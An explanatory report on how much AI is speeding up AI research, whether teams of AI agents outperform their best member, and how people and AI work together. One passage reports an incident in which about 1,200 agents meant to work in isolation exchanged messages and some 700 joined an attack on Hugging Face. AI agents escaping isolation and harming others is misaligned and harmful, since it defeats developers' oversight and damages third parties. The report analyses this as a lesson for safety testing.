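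That condition can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code, with the rest depending on other work. Eight times as much useful code would then double output. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount rises only fourfold, and output rises by about 59 per cent.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

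If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

First, progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, any speedup must come from software. Suppose larger runs used to provide half of all progress. To double the overall rate from ½ + ½ to ½ + 1½, software must improve three times as fast. If larger runs used to provide a third, software must improve 2.5 times as fast.

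Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to improve software three times as fast with the same computing power. The table applies both steps to METR's estimates.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of software progress | Speed-up of researchers |
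|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 times | 3.85 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Cotra's third step is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. She therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and notes that this is close to the 12 times in the staff polls. She means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in one day, including reading, thinking and meetings, which would help more than having ten extra colleagues.

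The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it seems, because small changes in METR's estimate imply very different speed-ups. If the estimate were 1.4, researchers would need to be only about three times as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier Redwood Research post about staff claims, describes even a fourfold speed-up of this kind as very unlikely.

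If Cotra is right, the result is also evidence against the tightest limits on computing power in Whitfill and Wu's model, under which no number of extra researchers could speed up software progress this much. But METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, so more chips for experiments could still have contributed to the speedup.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures

Anthropic has been more cautious in public than METR. In an August risk report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It also lowered its confidence in that judgement, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

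A private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

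Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. In early November it wrote in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

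Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The evidence doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, because METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. If progress was unusually slow for part of that period, Anthropic could be at twice the average but less than twice the fastest rate. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will report how fast it is progressing and where it stands under the policy.

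Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. It put this share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude models made the ratings behind these estimates, so their accuracy depends partly on how well the models judge their own work.

These two values alone are weak evidence of when AI will lead most of the research. A straight line from 1 to 26 per cent would reach 51 per cent in February 2027. An S-curve, in which the ratio of AI-led to human-led work keeps growing by the same factor, would reach about 92 per cent by then. The commentator Benjamin Todd, cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

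AI's share of the work can also differ from its share of the progress, because people may hand over the easiest tasks first. If Claude led 26 per cent of the work, measured by the time people would need for it, and finished that part instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast with the other 74 per cent unchanged. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

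OpenAI has published less that outsiders can compare with these figures. The Indian Express quotes the company's claim to be "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That target doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

### Research without human direction

It is easier for AI to help a researcher than to replace one. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some staff described early signs that it might soon.

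Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. The team repeated one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

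The design has an advantage over benchmarks because the questions were open-ended, the models couldn't have learned the answers from the internet, and the judges knew the subject well. But the judges had worked out their own approach, and might have rated a different one too harshly.

The study's main weakness is its sample of two. An agent that succeeded half the time would have a one-in-four chance of failing twice. The success rate would have to be above about 78 per cent for that chance to fall below one in twenty, so two failures are strong evidence only against success rates that high. The study is good evidence that these agents weren't reliable researchers, but it doesn't show that they never produce acceptable work. It also doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, because an agent that can do all the engineering is very useful to a person who knows which experiments are worth doing.

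### When a speed-up becomes a self-sustaining loop

None of these measurements directly shows whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because AI could double the pace of research without the pace ever rising further. According to METR's summary, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Whether it is depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows rather than on its current size.

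Cotra's third step helps to explain why. Before AI contributed much, companies kept progress steady by adding people and chips just quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If software now improves *m* times as fast, ideas also get harder to find *m* times as fast. Research effort then has to grow *m* times as fast to keep up. People and chips that increase at their old rate supply only 1/*m* of the necessary growth, so AI has to supply the rest:

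share supplied by AI = 1 − 1/*m*

For example, if software improves 2.5 times as fast as before and holds that pace, people and chips supply 40 per cent of the growth in research effort and AI supplies 60 per cent. If AI could supply all of it, the company could stop hiring and buying chips without slowing progress. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate even with fixed staff and chips.

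This calculation doesn't require a value for *r*, the returns to research effort, but it assumes that the faster pace has held. The next table applies it to METR's estimates, as if AI had caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace | Share supplied by AI | Increase needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13 to 17% | 6 to 8 times |
| 1.4 times | 38 to 44% | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
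| 1.9 times | 57 to 64% | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| 2.9 times | 74 to 79% | 1.3 to 1.4 times |

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. Only METR's lowest estimate implies a gap that large, though the comparison is rough because Naam calculated his figure differently. At METR's central estimate of 1.9, AI would have to contribute about 1.7 times as much to reach the threshold, or about twice as much if it caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic is much closer to the threshold than Naam thought.

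That depends on the pace having held for a year. Suppose instead that AI tripled the speed of software research once and never sped it up further. With Chan and colleagues' starting pace and value of β, and with people and chips increasing as before, software progress would slow to about 1.4 times its old pace after six months and 1.1 times after a year. Averaged over the year, software would improve about 1.5 times as fast as before, and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. METR's central estimate is too high for a boost that fades like this, but a figure of 1.3 wouldn't surprise METR.

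Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A loop below the threshold wouldn't compound like this without more people and chips, but it could cross the threshold if AI's contribution grew faster as agents took over more of the research. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

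A company could test this most clearly by keeping its research staff and chips constant for several months while still giving its researchers the latest AI models. If AI supplied 60 per cent of the necessary growth, each doubling of software quality would take about a third longer than the last. If each doubling came faster than the last, the loop would have passed the threshold. Without such a test, the yearly figures that researchers already want from AI companies would help show whether AI or ordinary investment was driving the change.

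Another year of benchmark scores would help less, unless the tests become harder. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and a model that already solves nearly every problem on a test can't score much higher, however quickly it is improving.

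## Whether groups of AI systems outperform their best member

Chan and colleagues report that staff at leading AI companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems. Even a successful team shows collective intelligence only if working together produces a better result than any one member could achieve alone with the same total computation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write most of this test as a formula:

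*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the results of the members working alone, *I* is the way they interact, and *g* is the group's result.

The formula leaves out cost, which can decide the outcome. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. They write ten answers between them, and each agent also has to read four answers by others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds costs as much as

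*KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *q*

separate answers, where *q* is the answer's share of all the text that a model reads and writes to answer once. If the question and the answer are equally long, *q* is ½, and this debate costs as much as 20 separate answers. A fair comparison gives a single model the same budget. It could think for longer, or answer the question 20 times and settle on its most common answer.

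A group and its rival can rarely be given exactly equal resources, because resources include tokens, money, time and tool use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore uses a one-sided rule. If a group fails to beat a rival that used no more resources, working together didn't help. A group's win counts only if the rival used at least as many resources as the group.

A group that fails this test can still be useful. A search that would take one agent four days might take a hundred agents one hour, at the same cost and with the same result. The time saved could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

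### Why a vote can beat the voters

The classic argument that a group can outperform its members comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time, because about 61 people vote correctly on average and the number rarely falls below 51. With only 11 voters, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time.

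By the same arithmetic, majority voting can make a group less accurate than its members. If each of the 101 voters is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Even a vote that is usually right can be less accurate than the best member. If one expert is right 99 per cent of the time and the vote is right less often, the group should let the expert decide.

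Voting is unnecessary when someone can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof. Some AI research can also be checked, because researchers can measure whether a new training method is cheaper. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. But one agent that made all 100 attempts in turn would do equally well, so this kind of success doesn't show that agents gain from working together.

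### When the voters make the same mistakes

Condorcet's result depends on independent errors. Suppose that *n* agents estimate the same quantity, that each agent's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

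Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows how much of a single agent's error variance remains after averaging.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

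If the correlation between the copies' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging any number of copies removes at most half of the variance, so the average of a million copies is about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates.

Shared errors can even make a vote worse than a single answer. Suppose each copy of a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half. One copy is right 60 per cent of the time overall, like Condorcet's voters. But a majority vote of 101 copies gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it scores about 50 per cent.

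Copies of one model are likely to share many errors because they learned the same things from the same data. Randomness in how a model generates text makes their answers differ, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports results from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues covering 14 combinations of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a vote among five answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent and every question equally hard, a majority of five would have been right 79.5 per cent of the time. Voting therefore achieved about 60 per cent of the gain expected from independent errors, though the comparison is loose because accuracy varied between models and tests.

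One company might run millions of AI researchers. If they tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same problems, doubling their number adds less than doubling a varied workforce would. This lowers λ, the exponent in the growth equation for AI research that represents how much extra researchers help.

### What makes some human groups better than others

Human groups differ in how well they use their members. In a 2010 study in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for just over 40 per cent of the differences in performance. According to Li and colleagues, this factor depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability.

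Other psychologists dispute this. From three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' own IQs explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that year that the evidence for a general factor was weak. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor that depended more on how people worked together than on their individual skill.

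Even if Woolley is right, the factor only ranks groups against one another. A group could outscore every other group and still do worse than its best member. Her result is a good reason to study how AI agents interact, but it doesn't show that interaction lets a group outperform its best member.

### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues also had the five copies of each model debate. After the debate, the group was right 71.5 per cent of the time, which is better than the 67.0 per cent for one answer but about three points below the simple vote. The vote used the agents' answers from the first round of the debate, so the discussion that followed took more computation and made the result worse.

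A small model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how debate can raise or lower accuracy. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability *b*. Over many rounds, accuracy moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, agents that start at 67 per cent accuracy fall to 63.5 per cent after one round and 61.8 after two, and end up near 60. Agents that start below 60 per cent improve. Debate therefore helps weak agents but harms strong ones unless they are good at recognising when they are right.

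Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies of agent groups. They contained 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single answer and which also included a result for repeated answers. In 53 of these, the group's advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. On average, groups scored 4.2 percentage points below rivals that had repeated answers or a matched budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why a group may not outperform a single agent. A message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that reads all the material and uses it perfectly will do at least as well as agents that depend on one another's messages. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, so Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when the material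 is long or full of distractions.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens for thinking, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, and debate, the best of five group designs, averaged 38.0. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 and the single agent 29.0, although Tran and Kiela think a budget that small allows no useful reasoning. They equalised only the tokens spent on thinking, so the groups had extra tokens for messages but still did no better than the single agent at the larger budget. The models tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the questions are short compared with a research project.

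The theoretical argument doesn't apply when members start with different information. Suppose three agents each hold a secret digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. One or two agents can only guess, but all three can answer with certainty if they share their digits. Models don't always manage to pool what they know, however. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with an open-weight model, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a four-option question and did worse than random guessing.

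### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The largest controlled comparison shows both big gains and big losses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four designs:

- Independent: the agents work apart, and a program joins their answers together without a vote.
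- Centralised: a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and the other agents can also talk to one another.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, and the change relative to the single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
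| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. The planning tasks are short sequences of steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. Teams split these steps among agents that had nothing useful to do separately, and spent much of their budget on messages. On average across all tasks and designs, working in a team lowered performance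 by 0.3 per cent.

The small gains in the table are weak evidence, because choosing the best of four designs after the experiment favours the teams. The large gain in financial analysis is more convincing, but its size is uncertain. Kim, Gu and colleagues write that every design had the same number of reasoning tokens, but also report that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The losses in planning are stronger evidence than the gains in finance, because the teams did worse even if they used more tokens.

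Kim, Gu and colleagues also find that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The office tasks are an exception, and under stricter statistical tests they treat the underlying pattern as suggestive, not confirmed. If the pattern holds, teams will help less with today's tasks as models improve. Teams may still help with other work, because people will give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than 45 per cent of the time.

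Mixing different models might reduce the errors that agents share. Among 13 mixed teams doing web research, however, the centralised ones did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised ones did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger model. Mixing models helps only if the weaker ones don't add too many errors of their own.

The teams in these experiments were small. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and one of the two models tested did best with seven. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in software development, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This doesn't show whether the teams wrote better software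 than a single agent.

These limits don't rule out very large groups, because most members would never need to talk to one another. Evans and colleagues imagine groups forming inside groups, and 14 levels of groups of eight could hold more than four trillion agents. But each level would pass a summary to the next, and each summary could lose information. Results from teams of nine aren't enough to predict how well such a structure would work.

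AI research includes both parallel and sequential work, because agents can run experiments at the same time but need the results to choose the next ones. A team should therefore help most with running each round of experiments and least with choosing the next round.

### Debates inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also see societies inside individual reasoning models. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers collected the reasoning that models wrote while working on 8,262 problems and had another model label it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, asked a question and then answered it more often than an ordinary model built on the same base, by about 35 percentage points after adjusting for length. It also changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more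 often.

To test whether this style improves reasoning, Kim, Lai and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a smaller model, with eight billion parameters, that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened the pattern while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. The model became more conversational, and its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they reversed the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

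Evans and colleagues made a model more accurate by strengthening the conversational structure of its reasoning, and they changed nothing else directly. But this also made the model check its results and backtrack from failed attempts more often, and those habits could improve accuracy without any debate. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their broader claim that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems.

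Two of the results suggest that conversation may not be the main cause. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random unrelated one, far less than the 28 points from the surprise pattern. Reversing the surprise pattern made the model less conversational but lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points, so the model didn't seem to depend much on conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues are more careful in their own discussion, writing that the social structure "might" be part of how the model reasons.

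Their training experiment supports the conversational explanation better. They trained small models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems with the same correct answers, then rewarded the models for solving arithmetic puzzles. After 40 steps of reward training, one model reached 38 per cent accuracy if it had first been trained on dialogues and 28 per cent if it had been trained on monologues. For another model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. The dialogues may also have contained more examples of trying and rejecting ideas, so a further test should use dialogues and monologues with the same number of attempts and corrections.

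Even if inner debate improves reasoning, it isn't an example of a group outperforming its best member, because only one model is involved. It may even weaken the case for groups. If a single model can run the debate internally, with access to all the material, adding separate agents will help less.

### Two million agents that rarely reply

Li and colleagues tested a much larger group on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which had over two million agents when they published their results in April 2026. They posted problems there without saying that they were running an experiment, and watched what the other agents did.

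The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too difficult for leading models. Two of the models that often power Moltbook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of them correctly alone. On Moltbook, 0.14 per cent of the discussions produced the right answer, mostly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

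On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion produced the right answer three times, while the two models on their own got five and seven right. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models as extra material, after removing any that contained an explicit answer. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

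Agents left most posts unanswered even when the tasks were easier. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at the other 10 were correct. Another task only required agents to continue a sequence of numbers. Of 50 such posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the other 15 were correct.

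This is good evidence that putting millions of capable agents on one platform doesn't make them collectively intelligent. It also weakens the case that Moltbook is an early sign of the agent societies that Evans and colleagues expect. But it isn't evidence that an organised society would fail. Unlike the models they were compared with, Moltbook's agents weren't told to answer. They had no particular reason to answer a stranger's question, and they spent almost no computing power on the problems.

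### Coordination that nobody planned

In July 2026, a group of AI agents formed on its own. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents evaluation tasks that each was supposed to do in isolation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

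Hundreds of agents can therefore coordinate even when their developer wants to keep them apart. One likely reason for the contrast with Moltbook is that these agents had similar tasks, so they could use one another's results.

The incident doesn't show that the group was more capable than its best member. Testing this would require giving the same total computing power to one agent, or to 700 agents that really were isolated, and comparing the results with the group's. The number of participants also doesn't show how many contributed anything useful, or whether the 700 had become a single agent with a goal of its own, since many separate agents can work towards the same result.

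The clearest lesson is that unwanted behaviour can be correlated across agents, just as errors can. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of joining such an effort, about 12 would have joined, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to do so. A developer that tests one agent for safety and finds that it rarely misbehaves can't assume that only a few will misbehave when a thousand are running and able to communicate.

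## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

Copies of one model share many of their errors, so a group of them might gain more from a different kind of thinker, such as a person. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider predicted a partnership in which people set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He had kept a record of his own work in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on searching, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he would have needed only the other 15 per cent of the time, making him almost seven times as fast. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

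Licklider conceded that machines alone might eventually do most thinking. He suggested that people would first have perhaps 15 good years of working with them, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a trained person, together with their tools, language and working methods, as a single system that engineers could improve. Engelbart proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the added ability to pursue the next ones. He wanted to start by helping programmers. This is a self-improving loop that includes people, and because they have to learn the new tools and methods in each round, the loop can't run faster than they learn.

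### The rise and fall of centaur chess

Chess has the longest record of how partnerships between people and computers change as the computers improve. Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played Veselin Topalov in the first "Advanced Chess" match in León in 1998, in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation.

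In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams that combined the two became known as centaurs. In Kasparov's account, they dominated even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a specialised chess machine. The winners were two amateurs using three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398. Without help, the higher-rated of the two could expect to score about one point in 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one. The amateurs clearly didn't win because of their chess knowledge, but one tournament is slender evidence for a general rule.

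In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer chess program to compare the moves of centaurs, or human-computer teams, with those of computers playing alone. He looked at the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, the centaurs' best years, and computer-only games from the same period. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as the newer program. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', mainly because of one set of computer matches that had allowed more thinking time.

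In November 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* that the turning point in freestyle chess might be near. The following year's results support him. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs (humans working with programs) led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5. This lead is equivalent to about 40 rating points, but with only 96 games, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen. Centaurs had also played White, who moves first, more often. With equal colours, they would have scored about 54 per cent instead of 56. One private program on powerful hardware scored evenly against them over 30 games.

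Arno Nickel, who directed the tournament, said people still helped by comparing programs that disagreed, deciding which positions deserved longer analysis, and steering towards openings that suited them. But people also lost time and made operating mistakes, unlike the programs.

By 2017, centaurs (people playing with the help of programs) had lost almost all of their lead over programs playing alone. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant posting as Ozymandias reported that two entrants whose programs played alone had 11.5 points after 20 rounds, while the best centaurs had 11. Ozymandias still thought a centaur played better, but by too little to matter. Another player disagreed, saying that his feel for an attack helped him choose between moves the programs rated about equally.

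People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) shows a 2017 game that Jon Edwards won with a new idea, "human inspired and computer confirmed". When he won the world title a few years later, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He attributed the narrow margin to programs based on neural networks, which had left people very little to find. By 2024, a program had even taken over the job of choosing between programs, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

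The human contribution therefore shrank from decisive to negligible in roughly 12 years. Chess may exaggerate this decline, though, because good play from both sides seems to lead to a draw, and about 89 per cent of the games in the 2017 event were drawn. When nearly every game is a draw, even a real improvement in play rarely changes the result, whereas scientific research has no known limit of this kind.

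*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would become a liability. A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, unlike most human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while human-computer teams were winning. This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection.

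### Why a helped person can do worse than the AI alone

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Measured against the better of the two, combinations did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required creating something, such as text or images. The gain on creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

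The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are better than the AI at a task also seem to be better at knowing when to trust it.

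A little arithmetic explains the losses. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *p*, and a person reviews each answer. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

*p* · (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) · *c*

The table uses a person who corrects 30 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils only 5 per cent of the right ones.

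| AI alone | AI with the person's review |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 94.4% |

The same reviewer helps a weak system and harms a strong one, because a strong system gives more right answers that the reviewer could wrongly overrule and fewer wrong ones to correct. To help a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, a person has to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone still does much better with the AI's help in every row except the first, where they do slightly better alone.

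Most of the 106 experiments used systems older than today's language models. Later trials show a similar pattern when the AI can do the whole task. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the model's reply.

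People and AI do better together when each has something the other lacks. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study didn't test the AI alone, though the AI couldn't have examined the patients by itself.

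Both studies used models that were well out of date by late 2026, so their findings may not hold for the best current systems. In AI research, the evidence from 2026 still favours people and AI working together, because agents speed researchers up but can't yet reliably replace them. AI research in 2026 may be like chess in 2005, in that people still add a great deal because the machines are weak at choosing what to examine.

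### Common ground and common mistakes

AI can also help people work with one another. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that mediates between people who disagree about politics. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

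In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better. The experiments also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a group doesn't become more intelligent by agreeing on a false belief.

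When many people use the same AI for help, their individual work can improve while their collective work becomes less varied, a loss that no individual notices. In a 2024 experiment in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

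Consulting the same AI can make a group's pooled judgement less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The average of their estimates has 10.9 per cent of one person's error variance. If they all consult an AI that halves each person's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.5, the average has about 25 per cent of one person's original error variance, more than twice as much as before.

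This example shows only what could happen, because nobody has established how much shared AI help raises the correlation in real groups. Groups could limit the damage by having members write down their own views before consulting an AI, or by using models from different developers.

### What people could add to a much faster system

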